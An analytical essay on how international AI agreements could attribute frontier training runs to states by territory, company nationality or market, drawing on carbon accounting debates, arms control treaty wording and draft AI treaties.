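# Attributing frontier AI development to states: territory, company nationality or deployment market

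## The three rules and the terms they rest on

Attribution means deciding which state's pledge on artificial intelligence a given piece of AI development counts towards. In November 2026 six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten AI companies backed a joint declaration on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories write that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed, among other things, to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and to monitor and report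 on them. When BetaKit wrote, the United States and China had not signed, and it was unclear how the declaration would be enforced.

A government that promises to limit, test or report frontier development has to know which development counts as its own. A company can design a model in one country, train it in a second on machines run by a firm from a third, and sell access to it worldwide. Each of those countries has some connection with the model, and an attribution rule specifies which connection makes the development count as a country's own.

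### Terms

A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A training run is the computation that produces the weights or substantially changes them. Its size is usually given in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs. (The same abbreviation is also used for a machine's speed, which is a different quantity.) A processor that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 6,300 years to complete a run of 2×10^26 FLOP. A set of 25,000 such processors, enough to fill a large data center, would need about three months.

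The developer is the company that designs and directs the training run, often on machines it does not own. The operator is the company that runs the data center or rents out its computing power. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues data center projects outside the United States, uses a similar definition. It counts a company as an operator if the company runs the facility or provides cloud services from it, but not if it only supplies money or hardware. On that definition, a single building can have two operators, one running the site and another renting out the processors inside.

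The host state is the state on whose territory the data center stands. A company's home state is the state whose nationality it has. States apply different tests of corporate nationality, so one company may have more than one plausible home state.

Deployment means making the model available after training, either by running it for customers over the internet or by releasing the weights so that others can run it themselves. This also takes computing, not necessarily on the same machines. An Oxford study of large cloud companies, which ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* summarises, found AI hardware in 33 countries. Of these, 24 had hardware suited to training, while the other nine had only hardware for running finished models. So the training machines, the machines running the model for a user and the user may be in three different countries.

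The territorial rule attributes development to the state where the computing physically takes place. The nationality rule attributes it to the home state of the developing company. The market rule attributes it to the states where the developer offers the finished model or where people use it. Carbon accounting involves a similar choice between attributing emissions to the country where a factory burns fuel and attributing them to the country whose people buy the goods.

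### Territory, nationality and effects

The rules resemble the grounds on which states already claim jurisdiction, the lawful power to make and enforce rules. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, derives the two basic grounds from a state's defined territory and permanent population. Territory gives a state authority over persons, property and activities on its soil, and population gives it authority over its nationals wherever they are. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Fourth), a summary of US foreign relations law, has a section on each ground. H2O's open casebook page for *Chua Han Mow v. United States* reproduces the section on territory, and the casebook text of the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Walczak* (1986) opens with the section on nationals abroad.

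States invoke territory more than any other basis for jurisdiction. Part of its appeal is that an activity tends to leave its evidence where it happened, as Ryngaert notes in *International jurisdiction law*. For a training run, that evidence would include the processors and at least some of the records of what they did. How much of an activity has to happen on a state's territory remains unsettled. Ryngaert mentions a US court that found jurisdiction over a foreign corruption case because emails had passed through a server in the United States, and he considers such a fleeting connection problematic. The usual formula requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates, but international law does not define the phrase further, and states seldom invoke it to restrain one another.

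Jurisdiction based on nationality is meant to extend across borders. Home states use it to regulate what locally incorporated companies do abroad, for instance by requiring them to check their foreign supply chains for human rights abuses, and other governments have mostly not objected. They did object when the United States applied its sanctions rules to foreign companies that Americans control, but the United States kept the rules.

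Effects are the most disputed of the three grounds. On this ground, a state may apply its law to conduct abroad that causes harm at home. In the classic case, a French ship, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer. In its 1927 judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, the Permanent Court of International Justice found no rule that barred Turkey from relying on the fact that the offence took effect aboard a Turkish vessel, which the judges equated with Turkish territory. Those effects were physical, but Oxman observes that most disputes since have concerned economic effects, because economic activity in one state may have effects in many. He says the same of spreading information. A widely used AI model involves both. The Restatement's section on effects, as H2O quotes it, requires a "substantial" effect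 within the territory, which narrows this ground by an unspecified amount.

The market rule fits only loosely with jurisdiction based on effects, because states with large consumer markets can avoid arguing about effects by regulating at the point of entry. Ryngaert's example is the European Union's data protection law, which foreign companies have to follow if they want access to the EU market, whatever they do with data elsewhere. Selling a service to people in a country is conduct in that country, so the legal basis is territorial even when most of the conduct the law changes happens abroad. A state that made testing a condition of offering a model to its public would be relying on the same basis.

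### Overlapping claims over one data center

None of these grounds for jurisdiction excludes the others. Oxman treats them as alternatives, so a state may have more than one ground for jurisdiction over a matter, and other states may have grounds of their own. He also reports an argument that territorial jurisdiction should take priority and that other states should defer to it. Ryngaert sees no formal hierarchy, although in criminal cases the territorial state often exercises jurisdiction first because it is more likely to have the suspect in custody.

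The state that hosts a data center has a valid claim to it, and so does the operator's home state. Richardson and colleagues add the country of the users whose data the machines hold. In a dataset of 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, they found that 18% had US operators, and that those projects made up 48% of the total investment value. The estimate is rough because the team used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, relied on public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, and could not identify an operator for 53% of projects. It is still enough to show that the host state and the operator's home state commonly differ. The Oxford study supports this with another dataset. According to ITPro, it found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centers on their own soil controlled by a domestically owned cloud company.

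### Jurisdiction, enforcement and counting

A state can have jurisdiction over a data center without being allowed to enforce its law there. Under the *Lotus* judgment, a state may, at home, apply its law to acts that took place abroad, but it may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Ryngaert gives arrests, the seizure of evidence and the inspection of facilities as examples of enforcement. A home state can therefore order its company to report a training run overseas, and can fine the company at home if it refuses, but it needs the host state's consent to send inspectors into the data center.

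Several Western states issue or plan orders that compel internet companies to hand over data from servers abroad, and Ryngaert thinks it unclear whether international law allows this. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to give the government access to data wherever it is stored. They say that whether such a claim gives a government control of the data depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the governments.

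Counting is a third matter, independent of the other two. The parties to an agreement decide in its text whether a run counts towards a state's pledge. They may count a run for a state that cannot inspect it, or exclude it from the count of a state that could shut it down. There are good reasons to keep counting and control close together, since a state can hardly keep a promise about something it cannot influence, but the law of jurisdiction does not require this. Counting a run for a state also does not settle whether that state is legally responsible for what the company does.

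### The example run

One worked case will serve for comparing the rules. It is invented, numbers included, and resembles no particular company or country.

A developer trains a model using 2×10^26 FLOP under an agreement with a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The developer is a corporate group. Its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is in state A, and a subsidiary incorporated in state B signs the contracts. The training takes place in data centers in states C and D, and a single operator based in state E runs them. The developer then offers the model to the public.

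| State | Connection with the example run |
|---|---|
| A | Ultimate parent; 20% of use |
| B | Subsidiary that signs the contracts |
| C | 60% of the computing (1.2×10^26 FLOP); 10% of use |
| D | 40% of the computing (0.8×10^26 FLOP) |
| E | Home state of the data center operator |
| F | 50% of use |
| Elsewhere | 20% of use |

Some of these complications are deliberate. A and C each have two connections with the run. The nationality rule could attribute the run to A or B, depending on the test of nationality. C's share of the computing is above the threshold and D's is below it. This difference matters if each state counts only the computing done on its own territory, but not if the threshold applies to the run as a whole.

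E and F show how much a state's jurisdiction over a run can differ from what the rules attribute to it. E can regulate its operator's business in C and D because the operator is a national of E, so it has a legal means of regulating the use of every processor in the run. Yet the run does not count for E under any of the three rules as stated, because the operator is not the developer and E has neither the machines nor any recorded share of the users. F has no such jurisdiction over the data centers, but it can set conditions on the sale of the model to its own public, and it has the largest share of use under the market rule.

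### Gaps and double counting

A gap is development that counts towards no state's pledge. If A and B apply the territorial rule while every other state applies the nationality rule, the example run counts towards no pledge.

Double counting is the reverse, where the same development counts in full towards more than one state's pledge. Suppose A applies the nationality rule, based on the ultimate parent, while C and D apply the territorial rule to the whole run and each count their own share. All 2×10^26 FLOP are then counted twice, and the total across their pledges is 4×10^26.

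Under that definition, a run is double counted only if more than one state counts it in full. If C counts 60% of the run and D counts 40%, the shares add up to one run, so there is no double counting. A market rule that divides the run by share of use also avoids double counting. But if A, C and F each counted the whole run because the model is on sale in all three, one run would be counted three times.

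A run can go uncounted or be counted twice even when all states apply the same rule. Under the territorial rule, no member state counts the run if C and D never join the agreement, however many other states have signed. If all states use the nationality rule but A goes by the ultimate parent and B by the place of incorporation, both count the run.

The harm from a gap or from double counting depends on the pledge. If states pledge to limit the amount of development, a gap lets a run go ahead outside every state's allowance, while double counting uses up two allowances for one run and makes the limit stricter than the parties agreed. If they pledge to report runs, a gap leaves a run that no government has to disclose. Double counting produces two reports, which is mostly a nuisance unless someone adds them together to estimate the world total. If they pledge to test, double counting means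 the developer may face two sets of examiners with different demands. Taxation offers a precedent for taking that last burden seriously. Oxman notes that states have concluded many treaties to avoid taxing the same person twice, and suggests that they did so because the cumulative cost of overlapping claims, and the business it discourages, is most evident in taxation.

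## What the carbon accounting debate shows about choosing a rule

States have pledged to limit greenhouse gas emissions since the early 1990s. Negotiators assigned emissions to states using a method close to the territorial rule. Its critics prefer one closer to the market rule, and economists have calculated how switching would change each country's total. Both sides have had time to answer each other's arguments, several of which apply to AI with little change.

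### Territorial and consumption-based accounting

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, publishes guidelines for national inventories, the official accounts of each country's emissions. In *Reporting Guidance and Tables*, a chapter of those guidelines, Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova (2006) tell countries to include emissions "taking place within national territory and offshore areas over which the country has jurisdiction". A factory's emissions therefore count toward the country where it operates, regardless of who owns it or buys its products.

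Even this rule needs special cases for activities that move or cross a border. CO2 from a car counts for the country where the driver bought the fuel, even if the driver then crosses a border, and emissions from coastal and deep-sea fishing count for the country that supplied the fuel. Pipeline leaks count for whichever country the pipeline runs through, so leaks from one pipeline may be split among several countries. CO2 injected underground that later escapes across a border counts for the country with jurisdiction over the injection point. In several of these cases, Sanz Sánchez and colleagues chose a point where someone is likely to keep a record, such as a fuel sale, rather than the place where the gas enters the air.

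Consumption-based accounting starts from the goods and services that people in a country use. As Dawkins and Croft (2017), in *Consumption-based accounting reveals global redistribution of carbon emissions*, explain, it assigns that country the emissions from making them, wherever in the world the production took place. *Beyond Production-Based Accounting* (2025), a comparison of accounting methods in the journal *Climate*, gives the relation between the two:

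consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions in exports + emissions in imports

"Emissions in exports" are those a country releases at home while making goods for foreign buyers. In an invented world with only two countries, P emits 100 million tonnes of CO2, including 40 million from making goods for Q. Q emits 70 million tonnes, including 10 million from making goods for P.

| | P | Q | World |
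|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial emissions | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| Minus emissions in exports | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Plus emissions in imports | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Consumption emissions | 70 | 100 | 170 |

P and Q swap places, but the world total stays at 170. Every export is another country's import, so the two adjustments cancel out across the world.

They cancel only if everybody uses the same method. If P reports consumption emissions and Q reports territorial ones, the two accounts add up to 140. The 40 that P emits for Q's consumers are then in neither account, and the 10 that Q emits for P's consumers are in both. One mismatch has produced a gap and double counting together, and the shortfall of 30 in the total understates the gap. (Under the Paris Agreement, states that trade emission cuts with each other have to correct both accounts, for much the same reason.)

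### How much the method changes

A government can build a territorial account from data on domestic activity. A consumption account requires a model of world trade, usually a multi-regional input-output model. This is a table of what each industry in each country buys from all the others. Researchers use it to trace a finished product back through its suppliers and add up the emissions at each step.

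Peters (2008), in *From Production-Based to Consumption-Based National Emissions Inventories*, set out two ways of building consumption-based emissions accounts, which differ in how they treat imports that a country uses to make something else. Suppose one country makes steel, a second builds a car from it and a third buys the car. One method would assign the steel's emissions to the second country, which imported the steel, and the other would assign them to the third, where the steel ended up. The same question would arise under a market rule for AI whenever a company in one country builds a product on a foreign model and sells it in another.

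In an influential early study, *Consumption-Based Accounting of CO2 Emissions*, Davis and Caldeira (2010) estimated that 22.5% of the emissions produced in China in 2004 were, on net, for consumers elsewhere. The United States had net imports of emissions equal to 10.8% of its consumption emissions, or 2.4 tons of CO2 per person.

A policy brief from T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks linked to the G20, gives more recent national figures, for 2021. Consumption emissions were higher than territorial emissions by 48% in the United Kingdom, 36% in France, 25% in the European Union as a whole and 11% in the United States. They were lower by 8% in India, 9% in China, 21% in Russia and 30% in South Africa. If the two sets of estimates are roughly comparable, the American gap hardly changed between 2004 and 2021, while the Chinese gap shrank by more than half. A state that accepts a rule because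 it benefits from the current figures may therefore lose that advantage some years later.

According to the brief, trade-related emissions are around a quarter of the world total. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 for this year, so if that share still holds, the accounting method determines which states are held responsible for about 9.5 billion tonnes.

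Much of the difference between production and consumption accounting cancels out when countries are combined into large groups. *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* groups countries by the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. In 2021 the most developed group accounted for 44.7% of the world's CO2 by production and 48.9% by consumption. Goods and services traded between countries at different levels of development accounted for 18.9% of global emissions, but counting by consumption instead of production raised the top group's share by only 4.2 percentage points. The choice of method matters much more to a single trading country like the United Kingdom than to rich countries as a group.

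These figures are less direct than a territorial inventory. Peters warned that the greater uncertainty might make consumption accounts hard to use directly in climate policy. T20 Brasil responds that trade databases have improved enough that data are no longer a barrier. *Beyond Production-Based Accounting* partly supports both. It puts the uncertainty of a country's consumption total at about 5 to 10%, comparable to that of a territorial inventory, though the flow between any two countries is less certain. But the model behind its figures has detailed trade tables for only six years, the latest being 2014, and estimates the other years from GDP and trade data.

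Territorial accounts also have gaps, because a government may not collect or publish the data even though a territorial rule makes them easier to collect. When the comparison went to press, India's latest official report dated from 2020, Vietnam's from 2016 and Iran's from 2010.

### Rankings and population

*Beyond Production-Based Accounting* compares 23 large emitters. In its headline results, India falls from 4th place to 23rd and Saudi Arabia rises from 11th to 1st. These changes, the largest in the comparison, come from dividing each country's territorial emissions by its population, not from adjusting for trade. India emits about 1.8 tonnes per person and Saudi Arabia 29.6. Under consumption accounting, which adjusts for trade, India stays in 4th place.

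Moving from territorial to consumption accounting leaves most of the top five where they were. The United Kingdom climbs from 20th to 12th, but some of that climb may come from differences in the data, because the consumption figures cover only CO2 in 2021 while the territorial ones cover several greenhouse gases in 2022. Brazil's reported positions contradict each other, because the text lists it both among the five largest territorial emitters and in 15th place. The ranking also includes the European Union alongside France and Germany, so it counts those two countries' emissions twice.

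The carbon debate is useful to anyone drafting an AI agreement because it shows the difference between attributing an activity and scaling it. Attributing a training run to state C does not settle whether C's allowance should depend on its population, its economy or nothing at all. In the carbon figures, scaling moved countries further than attribution did. Two delegations could agree completely on the territorial rule and still disagree widely about what it should require of them.

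### Who should pay

Consumption accounting appeals to people who think those who benefit from emissions should bear the cost of cutting them. Rich countries import many carbon-intensive goods, so this method assigns them more emissions. It therefore also appeals to people who think the countries best able to pay should pay most.

Düvel and García-Portela (2026) think this gets the reasoning backwards in *Fairness in Emissions Accounting*. They imagine friends splitting a restaurant bill. If the friends agree that the highest earner should pay most, nobody needs to work out who ordered which dish. Similarly, states that want the rich to pay for emission cuts can agree to that directly, wherever the cuts take place. Whose emissions they are matters only if duties should depend on who contributed to the problem.

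Causal contribution alone doesn't determine which accounting method to use either. The producer creates the emissions, but would have had no reason to make the product without the customer, so Torpman (2022), in *Consumption-Based Emissions Accounting and Historical Emissions*, treats both as causal contributors. Düvel and García-Portela therefore ask who is morally responsible, meaning who could have known about the harm and avoided causing it. They conclude that consumption accounting does somewhat better on this test, because people in rich countries tend to know more about climate change and have more emissions they could do without.

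That conclusion depends on facts about wealth, and they present it as a moderate case. One objection they consider is that national totals treat rich and poor people in a rich country alike. They reply that each government can divide its burden more fairly at home.

Their two conditions favor the consumer's state for carbon, but would probably favor the developer's home state for AI. A developer planning a training run is likely to know more about its possible dangers than the people who later use the model, and it can decide not to go ahead. The point about the restaurant bill applies equally to AI. If rich states ought to fund most of the world's safety testing, a funding formula would achieve that more directly than an attribution rule.

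### Relocation to states without limits

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only some countries accepted emission limits. *CO2 embodied in trade* describes the resulting concern that a company could move carbon-intensive production out of a country with a limit and ship the goods back in. That country would report a cut, while global emissions stayed the same or rose. Economists call this carbon leakage. Counting emissions by consumption removes the apparent cut, because it assigns the emissions from making the goods to the country that consumes them.

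The amount of leakage caused by climate policy is disputed, since factories also move for other reasons, such as cheaper labor. Consumption accounting also creates its own distortion. Suppose a country with clean electricity exports a tonne of steel that took half a tonne of CO2 to make, and the buyer would otherwise have emitted two tonnes making it at home. Global emissions are a tonne and a half lower as a result, but the exporter gets no credit because consumption accounting excludes its exports, whether they are clean or dirty. *The narrowing gap in developed and developing country emission intensities* reports this kind of criticism and a method that adjusts for differences in technology. *National greenhouse-gas accounting for effective climate policy on international trade* (2015) goes further and argues that neither standard method reliably rewards what lowers global emissions and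 penalizes what raises them.

A developer can also move a training run to a state that has made no commitments. The run would then no longer be counted under the territorial rule, but would still count for the same state under the nationality or market rule. This is probably the carbon debate's best reason for not relying on territory alone, although it assumes that the developer's home state or main markets have joined the agreement.

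### Legal power over the source

The most relevant defense of territorial accounting is Duus-Otterstrom's *The Argument from Jurisdiction Against Consumption-Based Emissions Accounting of Greenhouse Gases*. Most of the debate is about who caused the emissions, but he asks who should have the task of reducing them. He defends territorial accounting on the ground that it attributes emissions to the government with the legal power to regulate their source.

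He gives two versions of the argument. The first is that it is unfair to make a state answer for emissions it could not control. The second is that, to be effective, the incentive to cut emissions should fall on whoever has the most control over them.

The fairness version seems the weaker of the two. An importing country has some control, since it can tax or refuse carbon-intensive imports, and giving it a share of the task doesn't have to mean blaming it. The effectiveness version rests on the fact that this control is less direct than that of the government where the factory stands. That government can order the factory to change its equipment or close, whereas a tax on imports does little if buyers will pay almost any price.

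Duus-Otterstrom also raises an objection to his own argument. Each government may well control emissions at home better than it controls emissions abroad, but another government might have even more control over those home emissions. For example, a powerful trading partner might have more influence over a weak state's factories than the weak state does. Whether the argument favors territorial accounting therefore depends on how power is distributed in practice.

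The objection carries more weight for AI, because there is more than one way to control a model's development. In the example run, C and D can send inspectors into the data centers or order the machines shut down. A can give orders to the parent company, whose staff designed the run and can stop it remotely. F can keep the model off its market, but in most cases only after training is over. The argument from jurisdictional control therefore favors C and D if the pledge is to inspect hardware, but A if the pledge is to make developers test their models before release. A drafter who finds the argument convincing would do better to define the duty first and then ask which government can carry it out.

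### Splitting the count

Another option is to divide each tonne between the producer's country and the consumer's, which Lenzen and colleagues explored in 2007. Peters applies this idea to national accounts by taking a weighted average of the territorial and consumption figures. With equal weights, P and Q would each be assigned 85 million tonnes, and the total would still be 170 million. Davis and Caldeira thought that sharing responsibility in some way like this could make a global agreement easier to reach.

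The difficulty is choosing the weights. Düvel and García-Portela report the objection that it is hard, in theory as well as in practice, to say how much each side contributed. The countries' interests are also opposed. P, the net exporter, would want more weight on consumption, and Q would want more on territory. If each gave its preferred method a weight of three quarters, each would report 77.5 and the world total would drop to 155. The weights have to be the same for every country, so the parties must negotiate them rather than let each government choose its own.

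In an AI agreement, sharing responsibility between states makes sense if the pledge concerns a quantity. States that had agreed to limit total training computation could count half of each run's computation toward the state where the training took place and half toward the states where people use the model. Sharing makes much less sense for a duty to test models, because two half-finished tests by different governments may be worse than one complete test by either.

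### Ships and aircraft

A cargo ship might buy its fuel in Singapore, fly the flag of Panama and carry Chinese goods to Germany for a Greek owner, with most of the voyage on the high seas. A carbon accounting rule could assign its emissions to the country that sold the fuel, the country of registration (which the owner can choose), the owner's country, the countries at either end of the voyage, or the country whose people buy the goods. These options include close equivalents of the territorial, nationality and market rules, and each has an obvious loser. For example, a country that sells a lot of fuel to foreign ships would oppose assigning emissions by fuel sales.

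The IPCC guidelines adopt none of these. Sanz Sánchez and colleagues tell countries to leave emissions from fuel for international ships and aircraft out of their national totals and report them separately, so that the global record stays complete. They do the same for multilateral military operations under the UN Charter. Peters mentions this exclusion from national totals as one of the standard criticisms of the territorial method.

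That is a gap in the sense used here, but a visible one. Parties to an AI agreement who could not settle which state answers for some class of training runs might likewise list those runs separately and leave them out of every state's count. They would at least know how much the list contained, and rapid growth would suggest that developers were using the exception. The risk is that a separate list makes it easier to leave the question unresolved, as it has for shipping and aviation.

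### Where the analogy fails

Consumption accounting depends on each traded good ending up in one place. If a person in Q buys a shirt, nobody in P can wear it at the same time, so it is natural to assign its emissions to Q. Durable goods are harder to account for but still manageable. Torpman imagines an apartment house whose construction caused 2,000 tons of emissions. It lasts 200 years and houses 100 people, so each resident is responsible for 0.1 tons a year. He admits that the division can only be rough when nobody knows how long a product will last or how many people will use it.

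A model has no equivalent of the 100 residents. People in every country can use it at once, and each additional user takes only some computing power away from the others. No one knows in advance how long it will stay in service. The developer can record where the model is used, and the parties could agree on a convention that divides the training computation by share of use, which would give F half of the example run. But those shares will change from month to month, long after the training has finished. Without such a convention, F and a country with 1% of the market can each reasonably count the whole run, because users in both have access to the whole model.

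The two activities also cause harm in different ways. A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and two tonnes have about twice the effect, so it makes sense to add up tonnes and limit the total. Apart from the electricity and other resources it uses, a training run does harm only through what people do with the model or what the model itself does, and that harm may begin while the developer is still training or testing it. A run of 2×10^26 FLOP isn't known to be twice as dangerous as one of 10^26. Countries also can't offset each other's training runs as they can emissions, because a dangerous model is no less dangerous if a neighboring state trained less than its allowance.

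So a world total of training computation is less informative to a government than a world total of emissions. Limiting it may still be worthwhile as a way to slow development generally. But pledges to test or report apply to individual runs or models, so the parties need to know that a capable government is responsible for each one.

AI has one practical advantage over carbon, because training runs above a high threshold are rare enough to list one by one. Two governments that both counted the example run could discover this by comparing their lists. Emissions come from so many cars, farms and factories that national accounts have to rely on estimates, and a tonne of CO2 in one country's account can't be matched to a tonne in another's.

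### What carries over

In the example run, C comes first by territory, A or B by nationality, and F by use, and none of these results is a measurement error. *Beyond Production-Based Accounting* likewise argues that each method of counting emissions measures something real, but that choosing one as the basis for obligations is a normative decision that data cannot settle. This also holds for AI, despite the differences between a model and a tonne of CO2. Governments will probably notice which rule favors them, so a proposal that presents its rule as purely technical is unlikely to persuade the states it disadvantages.

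The first choice may also be hard to undo. Territorial accounting has been built into UN reporting for decades, and the comparison in *Climate* argues that this has made some ideas of fairness easier to act on than others. Supporters of consumption accounting have adjusted to this. T20 Brasil proposes that G20 members agree on a single method for measuring consumption emissions, publish the results regularly and add non-binding targets later. It doesn't ask them to drop territorial targets. An AI agreement could base obligations on one rule and publish figures for the other two from the start, so that the parties could see who would gain from a change of rule before anyone asked for one.

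## How treaties and draft AI agreements word a state's duty

Unlike emissions inventories, which cover places, arms control treaties also have to cover people and companies, who can act abroad. The treaties use a few phrases to define how far each state's duty extends, and most of these phrases leave out at least some of what a state's companies do in other countries.

### Chemical weapons

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to turn the treaty's ban into domestic law. Each party must prohibit people and companies from carrying out banned activities "anywhere on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction", and must not permit those activities "in any place under its control". It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals wherever they are, but only to "natural persons" (human beings, not companies).

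Jurisdiction in this article applies to places, such as ships flying the state's flag. This is narrower than in general international law, where jurisdiction includes authority over nationals abroad. Control covers places that a state holds in fact, such as occupied land, whether or not it has legal title to them.

If an AI treaty banned the example run in the same words, C and D would have to stop it, because the data centers are on their territory. A would have to apply its criminal law to its own citizens who worked on the run in C, but not to the parent company for what it did there. A would still have a duty over much of the parent's work, because the Convention also bans assisting anyone in a prohibited activity, and staff who direct the run from an office in A would be assisting it on A's territory. The companies left uncovered would mainly be those that keep both their data centers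 and staff abroad.

States may go further than the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. The United Kingdom's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies to acts abroad by companies incorporated in the UK as well as by British nationals. The Convention's Article VI duties to declare chemical plants and open them to inspectors depend only on where the plant is, so Brazil declares a plant on its territory even if a German company owns it.

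### Nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is worded more broadly. Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The safeguards apply to nuclear material in peaceful activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". The IAEA's model safeguards agreement repeats the phrase almost word for word.

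Jurisdiction here applies to activities as well as places. Read literally, that could include a uranium plant that a company from state A runs in state C, since A has jurisdiction over its nationals. Control is a weaker basis for including the plant, because the state itself must have it. State A doesn't control a private plant abroad merely because it could regulate the owner.

The literal reading matters little for nuclear material, because the model agreement also has a handover rule. When material crosses a border, the exporting state remains responsible until the importing state takes over, no later than when the material arrives. The two governments agree on the exact point, and a country that the material only passes through takes on no responsibility. Only one state is therefore responsible for the material at a time. An AI agreement could do the same by making the host state responsible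 during training and the developer's home state responsible after training until release. Weights would need a separate rule, because a developer that sends a copy abroad still has the original.

Since 1997, many states have accepted a stricter IAEA agreement, the Additional Protocol. It requires a state to report certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle "carried out anywhere" if the state funds it, specifically authorizes it, controls it or has someone do it on the state's behalf. The Protocol covers private research with no such link only if it takes place on the state's own soil and concerns a few sensitive processes. If AI negotiators copied this wording, a home state that started licensing its companies' training runs would have to report their overseas runs too.

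A small change of wording can extend a state's duty to people as well as places. Each party to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines must suppress banned activity "by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control". A company incorporated in a state is arguably a person under that state's jurisdiction wherever it works.

The table applies each phrase to the example run.

| Wording of the duty | Does it bind C and D over the data centers? | Does it bind A over its company's run there? |
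|---|---|---|
| On its territory | Yes | Only for work done from A |
| In any place under its jurisdiction or control | Yes | Only for work done from A |
| Activities under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere | Yes | Arguably |
| By persons under its jurisdiction or control | Yes | Probably |
| By natural persons of its nationality, anywhere | Only for their own citizens | For A's citizens, not for the company |
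| By its nationals and companies, anywhere | Only for their own citizens and companies | Yes, if the text gives the company A's nationality |

A drafter who wants to include companies' conduct abroad should therefore name companies expressly and specify how to determine their nationality.

### The draft AI agreements

The most detailed AI draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They would also report runs above 10^22 FLOP and submit them for approval before they start. The 10^24 limit is far below current regulatory thresholds. South Korea's AI law uses roughly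 10^26 FLOP as a reference point, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The example run is 200 times larger than the MIRI draft would allow.

Each party would promise not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues define 20 terms, including "training run" and "AI chips", but not "jurisdiction". An entity within C's jurisdiction could be a company incorporated in C, a company doing business there, or anyone C may lawfully regulate. The draft also doesn't specify whether the developer or the operator "conducts" a run. On the broadest reading, A, B, C, D and E would all have to stop the example run.

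That overlap is useful for a ban, since any one of the five governments could act if the others failed. It works less well for reporting. If the developer cut the run to 10^23 FLOP, the ban would no longer apply, but the duty to report still would. All five governments might then have to submit the same training code and data, which C may be unable to get from a foreign tenant. Or each might assume that another had already submitted them.

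The practical arrangements are more clearly territorial. American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility" would have to approve each reportable run in writing. Parties would also register the location of every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. So if a foreign company rents machines in C, C would have to declare the machines and admit the inspectors. The text doesn't specify whether C or the company's home state must file the report on the run.

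*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds and also leaves jurisdiction undefined. Its clause on challenge inspections of suspected sites is clearer, requiring the country where the site stands to grant access within 24 hours, whoever owns or rents it. Another clause forbids parties to assist banned research, including by "hosting" it or supplying chips. This covers a party's own conduct, so a private operator's rental contract would come under it only if the operator's conduct counted as the state's. Each party must also prevent banned research by "any entity within its jurisdiction", a duty that again depends on the undefined term.

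In both drafts, only parties may carry out AI work that needs international supervision, and non-parties are "denied such access". That wording covers states but leaves open whether a company from a non-party may rent machines in a party's territory. The drafters of both texts present them as illustrations and leave much detail to annexes, where negotiators could add a definition. The book's drafters also say they are not well versed in international law.

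Two other proposals rely on trade instead of a duty to stop particular runs. Haydn Belfield has proposed an international AI agency to monitor domestic regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement under which states without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. This would put pressure on the state receiving the chips, which is usually the host. A tenant's home state would face little pressure, because the chips never cross its border.

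*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". The body would check whether a state's regulation and enforcement met common standards, according to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack). Certified states could refuse goods that incorporate AI from uncertified states. Systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes would be exempt.

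This puts pressure on states that never joined, which a promise among members cannot do. But it requires a rule of origin. If A is certified and C is not, a customs officer in F has to know whether "AI from" a jurisdiction refers to where the developer's parent company is, which in the example run is A, or to where most of the training took place, which is C. The certification standards would also have to specify whether a state's law must cover its companies abroad, foreign companies using data centers on its territory, or both. Otherwise A could regulate only data centers and C only companies incorporated there, and neither would regulate the run.

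### Private conduct and state responsibility

General international law also has rules on when a state is responsible for what someone else does. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in articles it adopted in 2001. Lawyers also call this attribution, but they mean deciding whose act something legally is, not which state's pledge it counts towards.

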